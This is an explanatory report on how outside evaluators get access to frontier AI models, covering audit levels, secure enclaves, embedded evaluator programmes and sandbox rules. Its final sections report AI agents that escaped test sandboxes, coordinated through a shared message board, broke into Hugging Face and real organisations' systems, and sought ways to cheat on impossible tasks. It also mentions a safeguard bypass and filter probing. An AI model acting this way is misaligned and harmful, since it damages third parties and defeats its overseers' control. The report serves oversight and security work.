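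Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with basic information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of safeguards.
- AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's own evaluations.
- AL3 adds full activations and gradients, complete internal reports and more than 20 business days of testing.

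They think companies could already offer AL2 and manage the risks with contracts and controlled interfaces. Lack of time may be the more immediate problem. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems. More documents don't help much if evaluators don't have time to read them.

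Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how far outsiders can rely on their conclusions. An audit at the first level, AAL-1, takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff, so they can catch carelessness or selective reporting, though probably not sophisticated fraud.

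AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to detect deliberate deception through continuous monitoring, and would cost several million dollars a year. According to the paper, AAL-3 is very difficult at present and AAL-4 is infeasible. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the practical obstacles well but would gain from a larger market for audits.

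The paper also warns that deep access to one model can be misleading. A developer may have dozens of versions, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. An audit could correctly find that the public version is well controlled but miss a more dangerous internal one.

### What counts as "sufficient" in the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice does not specify what counts as sufficient or "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues have tried to work it out from the code's measures and appendices.

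Charnock and colleagues find that the clearest requirement concerns time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. For outside monitoring after release, signatories also have to provide the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risk would be similar. Where it suits the risk and the test, evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results.

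The code recognises three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes AL1 the minimum. They acknowledge that others could read the code differently and that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply.

Their method is also weak because it determines best practice partly from what companies already do, so if every company gave evaluators less, the minimum would fall too. Hurel and colleagues decline to define sufficient access. They expect developers and evaluators to keep disagreeing about it, because a single definition has to fit very different tests. Until the EU or a court gives a firmer interpretation, the 20-day figure is the easiest part to check. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 days.

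### What government testers get

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have had some of the deepest access of any outsiders. They test models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of their safety filters to attack, along with details of how the filters work, their known weaknesses and the scores they assign. Testers can use the scores to see how close a blocked prompt came to getting through and adjust the next one.

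As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, even the most extensive outside tests, including pilots by METR and Apollo Research, had not included access to the models' internals. The testers queried the models through an interface and had access to chains of thought, versions with fewer safeguards and a few internal documents. Otherwise they relied on private assurances from the companies and one staff interview.

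Government testers working under a voluntary agreement cannot demand more access. The UK institute, for instance, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since 2025, the US center has had a broader national-security remit, which includes looking for hidden backdoors in AI systems from rival states. That work needs the same specialists as model testing, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough of them. They would rather have private auditors do most of the work under public supervision.

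### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues focus on the risks of giving private evaluators and independent researchers access to closed models, and leave out government regulators. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies. The report discloses that Google supported the project and states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google would have to apply any framework for this access to its own models, but the report doesn't obviously favour developers, since it opposes blanket restrictions and makes developers responsible for every technical control.

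The framework has seven risk categories:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or distils the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
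- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access outlasts the evaluation, and someone exploits it.

The report adds weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. It then rates each risk for each type of access. These are its ratings for four types:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals | Evaluation data and results |
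|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Low |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |
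| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without this type of access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, so a rating can be high even if no evaluator has ever attempted the attack.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and describe them as indicative and open to change. They published one rating per cell without showing how far the experts disagreed. The number of access types is also inconsistent, with six in the summary, seven in the main text and eight in the full matrix, which separates training data from evaluation data.

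### One request, worked through

Suppose a university group wants to find out whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The group asks the developer for output probabilities and activations for 60 days, or about 43 working days, about twice the EU code's usual minimum. It doesn't want to change the model, so only the ratings for querying and for reading internals apply.

| Risk | Rating: querying / reading internals | What the developer does | What developer and university do together |
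|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium / High | Provides a workspace that blocks export | Log and review sessions, agree on when to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Low / Medium | Limits the interface to the agreed task, reviews query patterns | Agree not to collect outputs for distillation |
| Safety bypass | High / Medium | Restricts access to parts of the safety training | Agree on how to report flaws |
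| Accidental exposure | Low / High | Installs tools that detect data leaks | Train the group, agree to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium / Medium | Requires hardware keys, applies least privilege | Check the university's security first, watch for unusual activity |
| Access persistence | Medium / Not rated | Sets logins to expire on day 60 | Remove people who leave, look for dormant accounts |
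| Weaponisation | Medium / Medium | Matches access to the group's clearance or task | Vet the group, set a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |

The framework's high rating for theft applies to a category that includes both activations and weights. Most of the danger comes from weights, which the group hasn't asked for, but activations can sometimes reveal weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. Someone who sees enough pairs of inputs and outputs for such a step can solve for the table, just as two equations can be enough to find two unknowns. If the input list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 sufficiently different pairs are enough, assuming exact recordings.

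Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Here, the group could record activity only between whole layers. Each layer combines many steps, some of which don't follow this simple pattern, so working backwards to the weights would be much harder. The group could probably still look for signs of underperformance.

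Activations are also difficult to export because of their size. At 2 gigabytes for every 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, a million tokens of text yield 2 terabytes of activations, twice the size of the trillion-weight model. Any egress limit strict enough to prevent theft of the weights would also stop the group from exporting this data, so the group would have to analyze it on the developer's machines.

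The framework is weakest on the 60-day access period. It has no rating for access persistence when evaluators read a model's internals, although Hurel and colleagues say elsewhere that this risk makes every type of access more dangerous. Membership in university groups changes often. If a student leaves on day 30, her login should end that day, but the developer won't know she has left unless the university reports it.

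The report makes either the developer or both parties responsible for each control, never the evaluator alone. When both are responsible, each can easily wait for the other to act, so the contract should name a person at the university who reports departures. The gap is bigger for a group that wants to fine-tune the model, because the report rates manipulation as a high risk for anyone who can change internals but lists no control for it. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which the report lists against safety bypass.

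### The LLaMA leak

Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023 by sending them the weights to run on their own machines, and the model soon leaked onto BitTorrent. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Hurel and colleagues draw on the letter to criticize Meta for distributing LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model". They blame a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

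They don't identify who uploaded the files. It could have been an approved researcher or somebody who got hold of a researcher's copy.

The leak is strong evidence against handing out copies, even to people who are nearly all trustworthy. If each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Vetting lowers each person's chance, but handing out more copies can easily cancel out the improvement.

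The LLaMA case is much weaker evidence against letting researchers study a model that stays on the developer's servers, since Meta didn't use that arrangement. It also doesn't show that the leak did great harm. Meta itself publicly released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which suggests it did not consider models of that generation too dangerous to share.

### The Mythos Preview breach

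Intruders reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access, not through weights released to researchers. When a model stays on servers the developer controls, the developer can shut an intruder out, which was impossible once the LLaMA weights had leaked. But the intruder keeps any answers already collected for distillation and any help already received with a cyberattack.

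Expiry dates on approved accounts offer little protection when a login has been compromised without the developer's knowledge. Monitoring for unusual activity is more useful, because it might reveal an intrusion before anyone reports it.

The breach is relevant to evaluators because they also work for outside organisations and hold logins that someone could steal or misuse. But it provides little evidence about whether approved researchers are trustworthy, because the reported way in was a contractor's access.

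In neither case is an approved evaluator known to have stolen anything. Hurel and colleagues illustrate their risk categories with real incidents, but only the LLaMA leak began with special access for researchers. The others involved ordinary customers, an employee, contractors or criminals. The lack of known thefts by evaluators is only weak evidence that they are careful, because so few have had deep access and companies may not disclose every incident.

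The risks evaluators pose also need to be compared with those posed by employees, who usually see more. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI developers regularly recruit one another's researchers. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Neither paper gives figures for how often these transfers happen.

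## Can outsiders examine a model without being able to copy it?

Developers want to keep their weights from evaluators, but evaluators also have secrets, especially test questions that could end up in a developer's training data. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "privacy problem" for any case where one side needs information the other wants to keep private.

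A developer has four main ways to let outsiders study a closed model without giving them a copy. It can offer an interface that returns selected internals, run the outsiders' code and send back checked results, share a secure enclave with them, or let them work on its premises.

To compare these, suppose a university researcher has 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and the model lies in half of them. She wants to train a detector, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to tell the lies from the truth. The model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token.

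| Arrangement | Who has to trust whom | What can still leak | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to selected internals | She trusts the developer to run the right model; the developer trusts her not to reconstruct it | Her conversations, parts of the weights | Study anything the interface doesn't offer |
| Code run by the developer | She trusts the developer to run her code unchanged and report the true results | Her conversations and methods, short secrets hidden in the results | Explore the data freely |
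| Secure enclave | Both trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to work together against them | Whatever the approved code releases, clues such as timing | Change her code without new approval |
| Work on the premises | She trusts the developer to show her what matters; the developer trusts her much as it trusts staff | Whatever she remembers | Publish what the developer redacts, or give others the data |

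### Requesting internals or sending code

With an interface, she submits a conversation and names a layer. The developer's server checks that her account may read that layer and hasn't used up its quota, then runs the model and returns the numbers. She trains the detector on her own computer, where she can try as many methods as she likes. But she has to trust that the numbers came from the model the developer named. The developer sees every conversation she submits, and has to watch for users who collect enough numbers to work out some of the weights.

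Developers seldom let outside evaluators examine a model's internals through an interface. Charnock and colleagues note that these evaluators often have limited access to models. An interface also limits research to what its designers thought to include. For example, if it returns each layer's output but not the results of the steps within the layer, a researcher can't tell which step produces the signal that her detector picks up.

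The developer can instead run an outside researcher's code itself. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an early forum post, tentatively suggested this for interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. The researcher would write the program and test it on a model with public weights. An engineer at the company would then read the program, run it on the closed model, check the output and send it to her.

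Checking a program's output works well against theft of the weights. Suppose a researcher asks for 100 four-digit accuracy scores, one for each layer. Even if her program used every digit to carry stolen data, the scores could hold only about 166 bytes. She would need about 6 billion sets of scores to extract a terabyte of weights. But 166 bytes is enough for a sentence or a few settings from a training recipe, so someone still has to read the code.

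This arrangement makes exploratory work difficult. If the researcher's program fails at layer 37 because the closed model stores its numbers in an unusual way, she may get only an error message and have to guess the cause. She also can't confirm that the company ran her program on the right model, which is the problem an enclave is meant to solve.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing area that shields its contents even from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two organisations that don't trust each other can share one.

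The proof starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before that layer runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip then signs a report listing all the hashes.

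Before sending any data, the researcher and the developer each request this report. Each request includes a random number that the signed report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. They then compare the hashes in the report with the ones they expect, which they can calculate themselves if the software is public and building it from the source code always produces exactly the same file. This process is called attestation.

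If everything matches, each side sends its material through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.

Attestation alone isn't enough, because the approved software might send the data out. Normally each side would read all the code first, but a developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do things like add or multiply numbers, and none can send anything over a network.

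With this setup, our researcher's request would go through these steps:

1. She and the developer agree on the test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both check the signed report.
3. The developer supplies a fake model with the same inputs and outputs as the real one, and she uses it to write her program.
4. She uploads the program and the conversations, and the developer uploads the weights.
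5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the program and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

### What the enclave pilots tested

Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran the first pilot in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They ran GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a biology dataset. Neither side had anything secret at stake. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. A serious evaluation would involve far more code, so those steps would probably take longer.

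In August 2026 Google announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the partners tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model on confidential questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's own staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, which makes the software that both pilots used, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

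The partners call the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "frontier-class", which overstates its capability. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to June 2025, over a year before the announcement. The model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what a terabyte of weights would need. So neither pilot used one of the most capable models of its time.

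The evaluators only sent prompts and read answers, so the pilot showed that an enclave can keep test questions private during black-box testing, but not that outsiders can study a closed model's internals this way. The method would allow that in principle. The organisations that took part wrote the technical report, which gives no test scores.

Companies already use enclaves to run language models commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that lets customers check which model and software are handling their data. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

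### Where an enclave can fail

The August pilot depended on trust in Google much more than the basic design does. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't remove all of Google's proprietary code from the enclave, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that handled its prompts. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical file, because the build uses private signing keys.

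An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. If the cloud company is also the model's developer, it already has a reason to want the evaluator's questions. The evaluator could reduce this problem by renting the enclave from a different cloud company, if the developer is willing to send its weights there.

The hardware has weaknesses too. If a chip's secret key leaks, an attacker can sign false reports and make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues list side-channel and fault-injection attacks among the known problems of earlier enclaves. A side-channel attack infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. A fault-injection attack disturbs the chip, for example with a brief change in voltage, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. Trask and colleagues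 expect new side channels when a model is spread over many chips, because the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how the model works. This matters most for the largest models, which need many chips and are the ones developers most want to protect.

Attestation also covers only the software the enclave loads. If that software has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it later and the signed report will still show no problem. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with the software testing it. That would require further checks during the test, because the measurements they describe happen at loading.

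### When the recording is bigger than the model

The lie-detector study has another problem, the volume of its data, which an enclave doesn't solve. Each token produces 100 × 8,000 two-byte numbers, or 1.6 megabytes, so the researcher's million tokens produce 1.6 terabytes of activations. That is more than a 1-terabyte set of weights, so an egress limit strict enough to keep the weights from leaving would also block her data.

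She can analyse the recording where it is and export a summary. The choice of summary makes an enormous difference to the size:

| What she exports | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | What she can no longer check outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recording | 1.6 terabytes | 148 days | Nothing is missing |
| One layer only | 16 gigabytes | 36 hours | Whether another layer works better |
| All layers, averaged over each conversation | 1.6 gigabytes | 3.6 hours | Which words triggered the signal |
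| One trained detector per layer | 1.6 megabytes | 13 seconds | What the detectors have really learned |
| The detectors' accuracy scores | Under 1 kilobyte | Almost instant | Anything except the scores |

Some research results don't shrink this well. A popular interpretability method trains a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, which are easier to understand. With 128,000 features, the network for one layer takes up about 4 gigabytes, so a set for all 100 layers takes up about 400. Exporting the full set at 1 megabit a second would take more than a month.

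Small summaries also make the research less independent. Suppose her best detector is right 95% of the time, but most of the lies in her conversations were about money and most of the true answers were about cooking. The detector may have learned to recognise talk about money rather than lies. She could test this in an afternoon if she had the recording, by comparing lies and true answers on the same topic, but she might never suspect the problem if she saw only the scores.

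If she does the analysis on the developer's machines, she can run that test, but only while her access lasts. The developer can see which questions she is asking and may guess what she'll find before she writes it up. Other scientists can't repeat the analysis unless the developer gives them access too.

The developer could ease this by keeping the recording for a year and publishing its hash. A second team could then confirm that it had the same data as the first. The hash wouldn't prove that the recording was genuine, because the developer made the recording. If an enclave made the recording, the enclave's signed report could at least show which software produced the data.

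### Working on the developer's premises

Outsiders who work inside a company, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, can look at the raw data, ask about it and follow up on surprises. In September 2026, after news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to set up an embedded evaluator programme. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the plan and spoke of "employee-like access".

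Anthropic went first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on a few subjects.

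METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, Anthropic also named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as an embedded evaluator before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or report.

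OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are the terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies:

| Evaluator and host | People and time | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most of what risk-assessment staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may publicly dispute |
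| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, due to start in early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Its report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

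Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align or control them. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how access requests work at OpenAI. OpenAI first reviews each Transluce staff member for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team works on OpenAI's devices and can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Before publication, OpenAI receives the report and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then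 to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for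 this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

On this evidence, Anthropic has largely delivered what it promised, though only to one evaluator. OpenAI has agreed to something narrower. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but its announcements don't make clear whether the embedded team's access contributed to them.

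### Are embedded evaluators captured?

Critics worry that evaluators who work inside a company will come to depend on it. The companies choose the evaluators, so a group that wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a more complete assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access. The two haven't settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while still negotiating the next assessment.

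The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their public promises. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same.

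Even narrow redactions can hide something important. Anthropic doesn't show METR its models' architecture, which is a valuable trade secret. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, safety teams that read the chain of thought would miss more, and METR might have no way to find out why. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models means the public won't learn what Transluce finds in them, however serious.

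Evaluators with privileged access can still show where they relied on it and criticise the company that gave it to them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public February report. METR tried to mark where this non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so that readers could see what they had to take on trust. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR had published similar findings about Anthropic's system in March. However, outsiders can't tell how often such criticism goes unpublished.

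The remedies so far rely mostly on disclosure. Transluce will list the access it asked for and didn't get, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. Readers then know that something is missing, but not what it is. Transluce also refuses payment from OpenAI, which removes a financial incentive, but access to unreleased models is itself valuable to a research group. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would help with the problem Von Arx describes. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter to ask for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

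Some of the companies' proposals could make evaluators less independent. The companies worry that embedded staff will carry know-how to competitors, so the negotiators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators. An employee with doubts about a safety test would be less likely to voice them with a colleague listening. Another proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would probably need two separate teams that couldn't freely compare what they saw.

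Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator, which chooses them and has legal powers to demand information, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September provides for independent reviews but, according to RBC-Ukraine, contains no clear instructions on how to conduct them.

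## How are test results and test systems kept secure?

When an evaluation ends, the evaluator has the test questions, the scores, a record of what the model did and sometimes a working attack. The scores are usually safe to publish, but a working attack may help a criminal more than the released model would, because the released model still has its safeguards.

Test questions lose value once they are public, because developers train models on text from the internet and may include the questions by accident. Suppose a model would get 40% of a 200-question test right without having seen any of it, but 50 of the questions and their answers have leaked into its training data. If it has memorised those 50 and gets 40% of the other 150 right, it scores 110 out of 200, or 55%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked test of refusals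 is worse, because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests looks safer than it is.

Results become more sensitive as they become more detailed. From a score, an attacker can judge roughly whether a model is worth trying. From a breakdown by step, they can also see which parts of a crime the model can handle and which still need an expert. Records of how someone got past a safeguard are more sensitive still. A reported safeguard bypass led to a US export directive against Anthropic in June 2026, covered in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

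| Material | What it contains | What an attacker gains | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | "Solved 12 of 40 tasks" | A rough idea of which model to try | Everyone |
| Method | Types of task, tools, number of attempts, scoring rules | Ways to prepare a model for the test | The public in outline, developers and evaluators in full |
| Transcript | Each step the model took, often with its reasoning | Approaches that worked, names of vulnerable systems | The developer and evaluator, and outside investigators by agreement |
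| Working demonstration | A usable attack, or a prompt that defeats a safeguard | The attack itself | Whoever can fix the flaw, sometimes a government body |

### What developers publish

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. In cyber testing, they can often report scores on benchmarks that others can also run. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The system card for its Mythos 5 model covers two newer benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find unknown software flaws.

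A score is hard to interpret without the number of tasks and attempts behind it. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. Developers can publish these numbers without helping an attacker, so they have little excuse for leaving them out.

Biological tests are harder to publish in detail. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans or the marking scheme. Readers could see the size of the effect but not judge whether a high-scoring plan would have worked.

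### Classified tests

Some government tests are secret even from the developer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic said in the same system card that it doesn't publish the results and the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The agency has good reason to withhold the details, because marking an answer about bomb design as correct would confirm a secret.

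Checking such a test properly takes a security clearance and an official need to see the material, which rules out nearly everyone outside government. Even Anthropic can't tell from a high-level metric whether the testers marked a particular answer correctly. As a partial workaround, the agency drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which used it to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Outsiders could in principle test the filter, but not the secret knowledge behind the list.

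Other government testing leads to fixes without being fully public. When the US and UK institutes test Anthropic's safeguards, they report their findings to the company, and Anthropic says this has materially improved its security.

### Keeping a test inside its sandbox

A hacking test is meant to produce attacks, and evaluators usually run it on a model with reduced safeguards. They therefore need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the attacks away from real systems. In August 2026, Anthropic set out rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

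Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a fictional company's database. Under these rules, the sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the interface that runs the model, and the evaluator keeps the keys for that interface outside the sandbox, where the model can't find them. Keys that expire when the test ends also help, because a thief who finds one in an old log can't use it. The evaluator checks this set-up before every test.

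Before the real test, the evaluator asks the model to try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally with a second sandbox around it. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another target.

The prompt then has to state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

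While the test runs, software monitors the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model acts outside the test's scope, the monitor ends the run and sends an alert. The alert should go to a named person on duty, since one sent to a shared inbox on Saturday may go unread until Monday. OpenAI now expects whoever receives its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

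Cutting off internet access can make a test less realistic. Attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. Anthropic allows exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. The AI agents doing the tasks escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

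The isolation failed at a service that all the sandboxes shared. Agents needed it to install software, but it had its own internet connection, and they found ways to misuse it. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although each should have been working alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

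Impossible tasks made matters worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board while looking for a way to cheat.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, security staff opened an incident, closed one weakness and later rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that incident didn't understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed.

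OpenAI was already using software to check models' reasoning for misconduct during many of its training runs, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its systems. It then quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training. It also began requiring that reasoning be monitored in all evaluations where models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

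### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

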